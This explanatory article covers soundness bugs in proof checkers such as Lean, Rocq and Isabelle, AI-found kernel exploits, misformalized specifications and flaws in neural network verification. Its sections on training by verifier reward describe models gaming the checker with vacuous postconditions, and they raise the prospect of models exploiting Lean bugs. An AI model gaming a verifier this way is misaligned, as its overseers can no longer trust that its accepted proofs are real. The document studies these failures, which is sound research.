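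Most entries include a guess at the risk. Several bugs require a specially made file or plug-in, so an ordinary user would be unlikely to trigger them by accident. But the developers thought users could exploit one bug by mistake. Enrico Tassi found it by running `coqchk` on a large mathematics library. Rocq had failed to save some of the conditions that keep its hierarchy of types consistent, so later files could violate them without Rocq detecting it.

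In the forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a Rocq developer says that any serious change to the kernel's theory traditionally needs a peer-reviewed paper, and that a few people regularly scrutinize the code. But the developer also calls the module system "fuzzy" and another part "outright broken".

Isabelle's record is harder to compare, because people disagree about what counts as a soundness bug. Paulson, one of its creators, acknowledges that it has had some. But in the 2018 mailing-list discussion *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, he doesn't count the circular definitions found in 2015, because he thinks users should take responsibility for their definitions. Someone who expects the system to reject circular definitions would count them. Mark Adams, who developed the small proof assistant HOL Zero, wrote in the 2012 thread that he wanted every development team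 to publish its soundness faults clearly. He did so for HOL Zero and paid $100 for each new one.

Lean had the cleanest record, with no soundness bug reported in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaborative project in Lean, still described such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent".

### Eight faults in a month

In 2026, AI models made it much easier to find bugs in proof checkers. A researcher using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness faults and for one more that they considered only a possible soundness fault.

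The table refers to Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It compares a proof with the expected statement and allows only a restricted set of axioms.

| Lean version | Date | Soundness faults fixed | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | One kind of declaration could contain a leftover variable | Comparator users safe |
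| 4.32.2 | 28 July | The kernel skipped some arguments in definitions of data types | Comparator affected; nanoda didn't have this fault |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Three more, in the module system, internal names and the recognition of statements | One affected Comparator users who didn't also run a checker such as nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August | Three reported by OpenAI | nanoda caught one, missed one and was immune to the third |

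Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three in the last row, which the company's internal models had found. Lean's developers fixed them in version 4.33.1. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, included the fixes and additional defensive checks.

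One of the three concerned how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. The kernel often checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it sometimes fails to recognize a pair as equal when a more thorough test would. That is normally harmless. But the kernel also grouped expressions it had already found equal, so its result for the same pair could change from unequal to equal depending on what it had compared before. A specially made input used this change to give a definition two parts that didn't fit together. An OpenAI agent produced two separate exploits, and nanoda catches both.

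Another bug concerned the difference between statements and data. Lean restricts what a proof may extract from another proof, so the kernel must recognize which expressions are statements. When it couldn't determine whether an expression was a statement, it treated the expression as if it weren't one instead of rejecting it, and so skipped the restriction. Both the kernel and Nanoda accepted a bogus proof as a result.

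The last fault was in the runtime, the supporting code the kernel runs on. The runtime counts how many places use each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits and could overflow, after which the runtime could free memory still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`, even though the kernel's rules were correct. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the fault didn't affect it.

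The developers also found that they had built some official Linux releases with an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Its bugs could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases. The kernel's line count includes neither the runtime nor this library.

Security organizations now record some of these faults as they do vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems. VulnCheck published *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) on 20 August, and four days later a Red Hat employee opened the company's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) for a medium-severity inconsistency in Rocq.

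### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fault fixed on 28 July became the best known because of how it came to light. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in almost a century.

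On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked for later completion, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length the Lean developers' explanation of what happened. When a data type contains other data types, the kernel creates a simplified helper type to analyse it. Some arguments don't affect the stored data, so the kernel dropped them from the helper type before checking them. One of these arguments could therefore contain an expression whose types didn't match, and a proof could use it to derive `False`.

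Ordinary Lean source code can't trigger the fault, because Lean's front end, the part that reads the source, checks the same arguments before the kernel receives them. The disproof instead used a program to send its definition directly to the kernel. The underlying theory was sound, but the kernel's code did not fully implement it.

Nanoda did check these arguments, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression took a field out of a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it where Lean's kernel never checked. The updated nanoda would have rejected it.

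Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. This showed that the checker was at fault, because a proof of `False` can't be correct, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is still open, could be. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released version 4.32.2 the same day, three days after the disproof became public.

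Few results attract as much scrutiny as a solution to a famous problem. If the same trick had proved an obscure lemma in a large verification project, people would have had less reason to check the proof.

### Did the checkers share a blind spot?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two longtime critics of formal verification, see the episode as a general failure. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they attack OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. Nearly fifty years earlier, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a proof through a social process of reading and criticism. They now argue that a checker can't replace this process, because the checker is also software that somebody has to trust.

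Their list of things to trust is partly right. A user depends on the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system, and the overflowing counter shows that a fault below the kernel can matter. But they also include the AI model that found the argument, and the kernel design removes that dependence. Once the formal statement is fixed, a proof from an unreliable model must pass the same checks as one from a careful mathematician. The danger from a model that searches for holes in the checker comes from the holes themselves.

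DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots", but according to the postmortem, the two programs had different faults and the proof needed both. The phrase fits two other cases better. Lean4lean, another checker, had the July fault because its author had carried over the relevant part from Lean's official kernel. In August, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel when the test for statements went wrong, although Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have that bug. Independent checkers can therefore share mistakes, but which ones they share depends on the code and has to be established case by case.

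Critics also warn that one false lemma in a core library could corrupt everything built on it. This is true until developers find and fix the kernel bug that allowed it. Users can then recheck the entire library, and the repaired kernel will reject any proof that depended on the bug. A mistaken definition would survive this recheck, because the proofs about it are valid.

### Paulson's remark, fourteen years later

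When Schmalz asked in January 2012 whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle, Paulson replied that he had never seen soundness bugs spoil a piece of work, but had seen many pieces spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes a 2016 exchange in which Paulson added that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false.

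The studies of verified software described earlier mostly support him, since they found most faults in unverified code around the proofs. The closest thing to a counterexample is IronFleet's faulty build tool, but that case didn't involve a proof kernel. No existing Isabelle project had depended on the gap in the checks on definitions.

The Collatz disproof doesn't refute him either, because it demonstrated a bug and no one built anything on it. After the announcement, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that he wasn't gloating, since somebody might find a monstrous new bug in Isabelle the next day.

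However, his remark assumes that users want to know whether their theorem is true. Such users have no reason to send malformed definitions directly to the kernel or to overflow a counter. Lean's developers make the same distinction in their September release notes, writing that the three faults OpenAI reported matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for a project that only processes its own code. For a team that writes its own proofs, a missing condition in an axiom is still a more likely danger than a fault in the checker.

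Adams replied to Paulson in the same thread, saying that formal proof was then mostly confined to universities and a few specialist firms. He argued that if it became big business, companies would outsource proofs to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs. He compared people who dismissed this risk to those who had dismissed computer security in the 1970s and 1980s.

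In 2026 the writer of a proof may be an AI model. Companies train models on formal mathematics by rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof, so a model gets the same reward for exploiting a bug in Lean as for finding a valid argument. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a wager on whether models will cheat this way. One bettor, Max, predicts that they will, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) keeps producing models that cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the Lean bugs it found. Lean's developers attribute those bugs to adversarial testing, which is a deliberate search for flaws.

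A bug that only "deliberately constructed" input can trigger was less worrying when only a hostile expert would construct that input. It is more worrying when a model may try millions of proofs and keep whatever passes, even if nobody intends to deceive. The 2026 discoveries also weaken the argument that a checker is sound because no one has reported a bug in it. Lean 3 went through its whole history without a reported kernel bug, but nobody had searched it with tools like the models that found eight faults in Lean 4 within a month. Lean is safer now that those faults are fixed, but nobody knows how many remain, and anyone who accepts proofs from outside has to allow for some.

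## What happens when AI writes the specification as well as the proof?

A proof checker accepts a false theorem only if the checker has a bug, but even a correct checker can accept a worthless theorem if the formal statement is easier to prove than the intended one. The checker verifies that the proof establishes the statement, but no program can determine whether the statement is the right one, because the intention exists only in ordinary prose or in somebody's head. Researchers use the term "misformalization" for a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of its informal original.

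Proving used to be slow, which gave people time to notice something odd in the statement they were proving. An AI agent can now write the specification, program and proof in one session, and its user may see only a message that the proof passed. The checker still catches mistakes in the proof, so most remaining mistakes are in the statement.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines what makes a formal specification faithful to an informal task. It treats the task as a set of pairs, each consisting of a permitted input and a correct output for it. The formal specification also describes a set of pairs, and it is faithful if the two sets are the same. The verifier has access only to the formal set, so measuring faithfulness requires other evidence about the informal one. Researchers have used a second specification, test cases and AI auditors for this.

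### Eighty faulty reference specifications

CLEVER is a benchmark for AI models that write verified programs in Lean. It has 161 small programming exercises, each with an English description and a reference specification written by a person. The model has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. Then it has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

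In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was a slip in the Lean notation, such as writing "and" for "if" or misplacing a bracket. The next most common error, in 21, was a misreading of the description. Four entries were impossible for a different reason, and two of these depended on unsolved mathematical problems, one of them about the Collatz sequence.

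Writing "and" where "if" was meant usually makes a requirement too strong, and trying to prove a program correct should expose the error. But in CLEVER's original evaluation, the best system proved only 14 programs correct, and no system completed more than one entry from start to finish. Because provers failed so often, a failed proof gave little reason to suspect the specification.

Even the stronger agents of 2026 exposed only about half of the faulty references by trying to prove programs correct. Claude's agent reported a faulty reference in 44 cases, but it also completed proofs against 34 references that the audit found to be wrong. GPT-5.4's agent completed proofs against 33 such references, and Kimi's against 24. These proofs were more common when the error made the reference weaker.

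Comparing two specifications of the same task exposed most of the errors. Earlier automated testing of the specifications had flagged only 18 entries. But a comparison can be vacuous too. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

**∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))**

which means that any program f meets specification P on all inputs exactly when it meets specification Q on all inputs. If no program can meet P and none can meet Q, both sides are false for every f. The theorem then holds even if P and Q describe unrelated tasks. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest demanding equivalence at each input separately, or a program that provably meets each specification.

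CLEVER's human-written references seem to have been worse than the AI models' specifications. On its first run, Claude's agent judged its own specification faulty in only 10 of the 161 entries, and the researchers also inspected its work by hand. Over all its attempts, Claude wrote a specification judged valid for 159 entries, but it could prove one equivalent to the reference, as the benchmark required, for only 67. Many of the references were wrong, and in 13 entries the description allowed two defensible readings and the agent never used the reference's reading.

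### Testing a specification like a program

Verus-SpecGym evaluates AI-written specifications without using reference specifications. Its 581 tasks come from programming contests on Codeforces. For each task, an agent reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Verus specifications aren't normally executable, so the researchers extended a tool that compiles them into ordinary Rust code. They could then run each specification on concrete cases and check whether it correctly accepted or rejected each case.

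On average, a task's cases consist of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. Many come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's solutions. When a hack breaks a program, it also produces a plausible wrong output, which a good postcondition must reject. A specification passes only if it gets every case right.

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
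|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The three open models in the study passed between 21.5% and 25.5% of the tasks, and often failed because their files didn't compile. Almost 19% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid case but also something invalid. A check that tries only valid cases would have missed all of these errors.

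One contest problem asks for pairs of numbers that are coprime, which means that no whole number greater than 1 divides both. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that amounts to the first line below:

```
!(x % 2 == 0 && y % 2 == 0)    // as written: not both even
gcd(x, y) == 1                 // corrected: greatest common divisor is 1
```

The first line accepts 3 and 6, although 3 divides both, so a program that produced this pair could pass formal verification. In another problem, a program must choose four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required a rectangle, but not the best one. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal lengths, so a program could have passed using sticks that weren't in the input.

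Misunderstanding the problem explains only some of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and asked it for an ordinary Python program instead. It solved 153 of them. The model is also inconsistent. It succeeded on 56% to 58% of the tasks in each of three runs, but only 35% of the tasks succeeded in all three.

When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. The true number of bad specifications may be higher, because a finite set of tests can also miss errors.

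Claude Opus 4.6 did far better in the CLEVER audit than here. The contest problems are harder, and each attempt was limited to 75 minutes and $2.50. Its scores here were low in all four groups of cases, which suggests that some of its files were unfinished or unusable rather than subtly wrong. The two studies also measured success differently. In the CLEVER audit, the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, while here a specification had to give correct results on inputs that people had designed to cause failures.

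### What training on the verifier's verdict rewards

A verifier checks proofs automatically and rarely accepts an invalid one, which makes it attractive as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. These rewards work reasonably well when somebody else has fixed the statement to be proved, but badly when the model writes the statement too.

Suppose a model is given a program, must write postconditions for it, and is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts the result. This reward does not favor useful specifications. Each extra postcondition is something else the verifier might fail to prove, so dropping one either makes acceptance more likely or has no effect. The safest postcondition is therefore "true", which every program satisfies. The safest precondition is "false", because it allows no inputs on which the program could fail.

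Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this when they trained small language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Models rewarded for acceptance learned to leave out whatever was hard to verify. Some of the postconditions they produced were

```
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures 11 > 10
ensures |rpn| == 0 ==> true
```

All three are true of any program.

The researchers then added a second reward, which the model receives only if its specification is at least as strong as a reference. The reference's precondition must imply the model's precondition, so the model can't exclude inputs that the reference allows. For those inputs, the model's postcondition must imply the reference's postcondition, so the specification can't guarantee less than the reference does. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, on programs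 it hadn't seen in training.

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Added reward for matching the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance raised the acceptance rate by almost 30 points, but the share of strong specifications by only 3. The contrast was greater for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The verifier accepted 92.8% of its specifications, but only 20.7% were as strong as the reference. The two models would have seemed equally good to someone who looked only at acceptance.

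The second reward stops a model from demanding less than the reference, but it inherits the reference's own mistakes. In this study Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references, and the verifier had checked only that the programs satisfied them. Yan and colleagues answer that a trained model can go beyond its reference, and they give the example of a program that looks for a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. The reference assumes that there is a princess and requires the program to return her position. The trained model also covered the case where there is none:

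```
ensures position.0 == -1 && position.1 == -1 ==> (no 'p' in the grid)
ensures position.0 != -1 && position.1 != -1 ==> (there is a 'p' at position)
```

The paper calls this specification strictly stronger than the reference, but a program that always returned (−1, 0) would satisfy it on every grid and fail the reference. Neither line of the specification applies when exactly one coordinate is −1. The researchers compare specifications by putting them back into the existing program, which presumably never returns such a pair, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the gap.

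### Auditing specifications for 500 real bugs

Bug reports are vaguer than contest problem descriptions, and the fix has to work inside a large program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. For each issue, AI agents produced a specification, a version of the fix in a verifiable language, a proof, and axioms describing the existing functions that the fix calls.

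In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib sometimes cut off part of a graph because it computed the graph's bounds from too few points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box that bounds the graph, and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large would pass.

Each specification has to pass a series of checks, some of them mechanical. The corrected code must verify against the specification, and the original buggy code must fail. The researchers also change one operator at a time in the corrected code and expect most of the altered versions to fail. If an altered version still verifies, the specification may be missing a requirement.

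In other checks, AI auditors try to refute the specification. They look for inputs where it disagrees with the real, corrected code, and they try to write an incorrect program that still passes verification. They also test the axioms by running the real functions, and a single counterexample is enough to reject an axiom. Another check runs a copy of the modelled fix alongside the real one on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For two of the three verification languages, an agent must first translate that copy into Python, which the researchers consider the weakest step.

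The auditors have a considerable advantage over a team writing new software, because they have the developers' fix and the hidden tests for each issue. Even so, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

They then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions:

| What the agent had to work with | Issues resolved |
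|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, the code, a verifier and an audited specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover the three verification languages. An audited specification helped the agent a lot, even compared with knowing where the fix belonged, but one the agent wrote itself didn't help.

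A successful proof gave little indication of whether the agent's specification was any good. For 84% to 85% of the issues, the agent's fix passed the tests and the matching program verified against its own specification. But when three AI auditors examined those specifications, they rejected about half of the ones for issues the agent had resolved and 92% of the ones for issues it hadn't.

In a separate experiment, the agent had to write only a specification and a program that met it. Between 46% and 61% of these specifications passed the audit, depending on the language. Most of the rest, 37% to 52% of all specifications, were correct for the functions they described but left out others that the fix had to change. Only 3% to 6% let a buggy version of a described function pass.

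The study also gives a reason not to rely on tests alone. After auditors looked for inputs on which the agent's test-passing fixes behaved differently from the developers' fixes, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper describes the difference as about a quarter of the test-passing fixes, but it is nearly a third (26.8 points out of 85.0).

These verdicts call for caution because they come from AI auditors, and GPT-5.3-Codex was a poor judge of its own specifications. The auditors in *SWE-Proof* must support their verdicts by running candidate programs through the verifier and testing the axioms on real code. This makes false alarms less likely, but the auditors can still overlook a gap. The researchers call the verdicts evidence rather than proof.

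### Erdős problem 124

Statements can contain errors even in mathematics, which is the easier case for such tools. In late November 2025, an AI system solved a problem that turned out to be easier than intended.

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version of problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, and within hours it returned a proof that Lean accepted. Early announcements described the problem as open for nearly 30 years.

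The problem starts with some whole numbers of at least 3, called bases, for which the values of 1/(d − 1) for each base d add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

The answer is easy if the power d⁰ = 1 is allowed. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with one 1 for each base. Suppose that the powers listed so far add up to T and that their sums cover every number from 0 to T. If the next power is x and x ≤ T + 1, then including x extends the range to T + x without a gap. So it is enough to show that T ≥ x − 1:

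1. For base d, let dᵐ be the first power not yet used. It is at least x, because x is the smallest unused power of any base.
2. The powers of d already used add up to 1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding this up over all the bases gives T ≥ (x − 1) · (the sum of all 1/(d − 1)) ≥ x − 1.

Aristotle's proof doesn't settle the much harder conjecture that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li made in 1996. Their version excludes 1, and more generally all powers below any chosen exponent, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The sums then no longer start with an unbroken run of numbers, which the short argument relies on.

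The easier version was already in the printed problem, and the Lean statement followed its wording. Erdős restated the question in two 1997 papers without the condition on common factors, and it isn't clear whether he meant to exclude 1.

The Lean file did contain a separate mistake. Its comment required the total to be at least 1, but its formula required it to be exactly 1, which made the theorem weaker. Alexeev noticed and corrected this, and Aristotle proved the corrected version as well. Lean would have accepted a proof of either version, so somebody had to compare the formula with the comment, and then the comment with the mathematical literature.

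### What to check in 17 million lines

The largest Lean proofs of 2026 are too long for anyone to read. One about Signal's encryption code has 5.3 million lines, and Alpöge's on the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge found his proof with Claude's help and didn't publish a conventional version because it would be too long for any human to check.

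The statement is much shorter. Lean's mathematics library defines it in a few lines under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the known "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, although Lean's version returns a value there.

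A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta`, the function named in the statement, is the zeta function. Its definition in the library is quite technical, but the library also contains proofs that the function equals the familiar sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so a mathematician who checks the statements of these two theorems doesn't need to study the definition.

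A small change to its statement could have made the theorem worthless. If the statement had covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, where the sum converges, it would have been vacuously true, because the zeta function has no zeros there. A 17-million-line proof could also define its own `RiemannHypothesis` with a different meaning. Lean's Comparator tool can check automatically that the final theorem uses the library's version, but a person still has to judge whether that version is right. For the 162 Lean proofs that OpenAI released with its mathematical manuscripts, someone has to make that judgment separately for each theorem.

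A day after Alpöge's announcement, Lean's developers expressed "full confidence", which the Hindustan Times describes as the closest thing to confirmation available for now. In an afternoon, mathematicians can read the statement and the theorems that identify the zeta function, but they depend on the checkers for the argument itself.

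## How do small errors affect proofs about neural networks?

A sorting function can be specified in one line, but nobody has written a specification for recognizing a cat in a photograph, because it would have to define a cat in terms of pixels. Researchers who verify neural networks therefore usually prove only that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. They became interested in this property because of adversarial examples, which are pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a network classifies differently.

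An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Let x be an image, t its correct class and ε (epsilon) a small distance. The robustness property is:

```
for every image x':
  if |x'[i] - x[i]| <= ε for every pixel i,
  then score(t, x') > score(j, x') for every class j other than t
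```

The margin is the smallest lead that class t has over any other class across all permitted images. The property holds if the margin is greater than zero.

### How a verifier bounds the scores

No program can try every permitted image, so a verifier calculates limits on the scores instead. Take a network with only two pixels and two classes:

```
h1  = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2  = max(0, x1 + x2)
cat = h1 + h2
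dog = h2 - 0.1
```

For the image (0.6, 0.4), the cat score is 1.2 and the dog score is 0.9. With ε = 0.1, x1 can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.5. The simplest method carries these ranges through the network. This gives ranges of 0 to 0.4 for h1 and 0.8 to 1.2 for h2, and then 0.8 to 1.6 for the cat score and 0.7 to 1.1 for the dog score. Because the two score ranges overlap, the method can't prove that the cat score stays higher than the dog score.

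But the cat score can't be at its lowest while the dog score is at its highest, because both include the same h2. A better verifier keeps the formulas for both scores and subtracts the dog score from the cat score. The difference is h1 + 0.1, which is never less than 0.1, so the property holds.

Larger networks are hard to verify because of the step max(0, …), known as a ReLU. If the value inside can be either positive or negative, the verifier can enclose the bent function between straight lines, which is fast but widens the limits, or it can treat the two cases separately, which can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations for n such steps. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the leading tools therefore usually give sound but incomplete results for large networks. A sound verifier never confirms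 a property that fails. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer, while a complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

### How much margin survives rounding

These definitions assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. If rounding changes each score by at most δ (delta), the correct score may drop by δ while a rival rises by δ, so the lead can shrink by up to 2δ. If the proved lead is greater than 2δ, the correct score will still be the highest after rounding. If it is smaller, a rival may overtake it.

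In the example, the lead is smallest for the image (0.5, 0.5), where the cat score is 1.0 and the dog score 0.9:

| Rounding error δ | Lowest cat score | Highest dog score | Does the proof still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.96 | No, the answer may change to "dog" |

Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller than this. But the property only requires the margin to be greater than zero, so a verifier may confirm a margin of a billionth. Some hardware also rounds coarsely to save time. In bfloat16, a number format common in AI chips, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. The verifier usually rounds as well. If its error could overstate the margin by η (eta), the network needs a proved margin above 2δ + η.

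Rounding also depends on the order of the calculation. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 2020 to 10²⁰ rounds back to 10²⁰. Subtracting first gives 2020. A network adds up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software library and the chip.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point error matters in practice. They trained small networks to resist adversarial changes, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They checked the networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and ran them with five implementations of the same mathematical operation. For each implementation and each of 32 images per collection, they looked for an altered version within the permitted limits that the running network classified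 differently, even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases.

Of the 82 failures, 66 involved the color photographs, on which the networks are already less robust. The Winograd algorithm, a fast implementation with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other four implementations each failed in 8 to 18 of theirs.

Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness of each image until the proof only just succeeded, so the margins were close to zero, and their result doesn't mean that a quarter of verified images are unsafe. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) partly addresses this limitation by reporting violations for unaltered test images, within the distance a verifier had certified.

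Jia and Rinard reject two obvious precautions as guarantees: verifying a network for ε = 0.1 but claiming only ε = 0.09999, and requiring a margin of at least 0.001. Shrinking ε slightly may leave the smallest margin unchanged. A fixed threshold means little because multiplying all the scores by a million also multiplies the rounding errors. The 2δ rule avoids these problems only if someone has proved a value of δ for the particular network and the software and hardware that run it.

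Some verifiers calculate such limits, but their proofs then rely on an environment assumption about the order of additions and the number format. Jia and Rinard recommend that these verifiers state their requirements. Otherwise, a company that verifies a network and later moves it to a faster chip loses the guarantee without knowing it, much like an seL4 user who installs the wrong network card.

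Another solution is to make the rounding harmless. If every exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error is below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple always restores the exact value, so 0.3704 becomes 0.37. A verifier can then reason about the exact numbers the network uses. Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such "quantized" networks than ordinary ones. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* also points out that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantized ones. A team that verifies a network and then compresses it for a phone has to verify it again.

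### A network that hides from its verifier

The 2δ rule is reassuring if δ is tiny, as it normally is for a network nobody has tampered with. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that a hostile designer can make δ as large as the scores. They modified a digit classifier so that a barely visible change to any image changed the label it gave, and then checked the modified classifier with MIPVerify.

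The verifier reported an adversarial error of 4.38% for both the original network and the modified one, meaning that some permitted change led to a wrong label for 4.38% of the test images. The correct figure for the modified network was 100%. Rounding inside the verifier's solver had completely hidden the added behavior.

Zombori and colleagues also propose adding a tiny amount of random noise to the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as a defense. Noise of one part in a billion didn't change either network's accuracy. Such noise permanently disables the hidden behavior in about half of all cases. In a noisy copy where the behavior still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers suggest certifying the noisy copy instead of the original, so that the approval applies to a network in which the behavior is either detectable or disabled.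 They offer this only as a remedy for their own attack and expect that others are possible.

Verifiers that compute sound bounds don't have the solver's weakness, but they still prove a theorem about the theoretical network, and the deployed program may compute something else. An attacker can design a two-class network that is harmless in theory, so sound verifiers accept it, but that swaps its two classes when it runs in one particular environment. The proof is correct for the theoretical network, and the error is in assuming that the deployed program behaves the same way.

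Such attacks matter most when one party certifies a network that another party built. A hospital that trains and verifies its own classifier has little reason to fear them, though it should still worry about small margins. A public authority that approves networks from outside suppliers is in the same position as someone who accepts Lean proofs from strangers.

### What the verifier competition found

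Neural network verifiers also have ordinary software bugs. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these tools on common problems since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool received 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for giving up and −150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancelled out 15 correct ones.

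The organizers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network on it. If no tool finds a counterexample, a tool that wrongly reports that the property holds gets no penalty. This is more likely in some problem sets, such as the one for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. That set leaves out images for which a standard attack succeeds, so a broken verifier that confirmed every property might do very well on it.

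Two benchmarks for neural network verifiers have known answers, which makes it possible to check a verifier's results. Every property in SoundnessBench is false, but the counterexamples are hard to find. A verifier that reports a proof of one of these properties probably has a bug. SAT ReLU translates 100 Boolean satisfiability problems into networks, and 50 of the problems have a solution.

The table shows the number of wrong results in the main part of the competition, which included both of these sets. The organizers counted them under two rules. Under the first, a counterexample had to exactly violate the property when they ran it. Under the second, it could miss by up to 0.000001.

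| Tool | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
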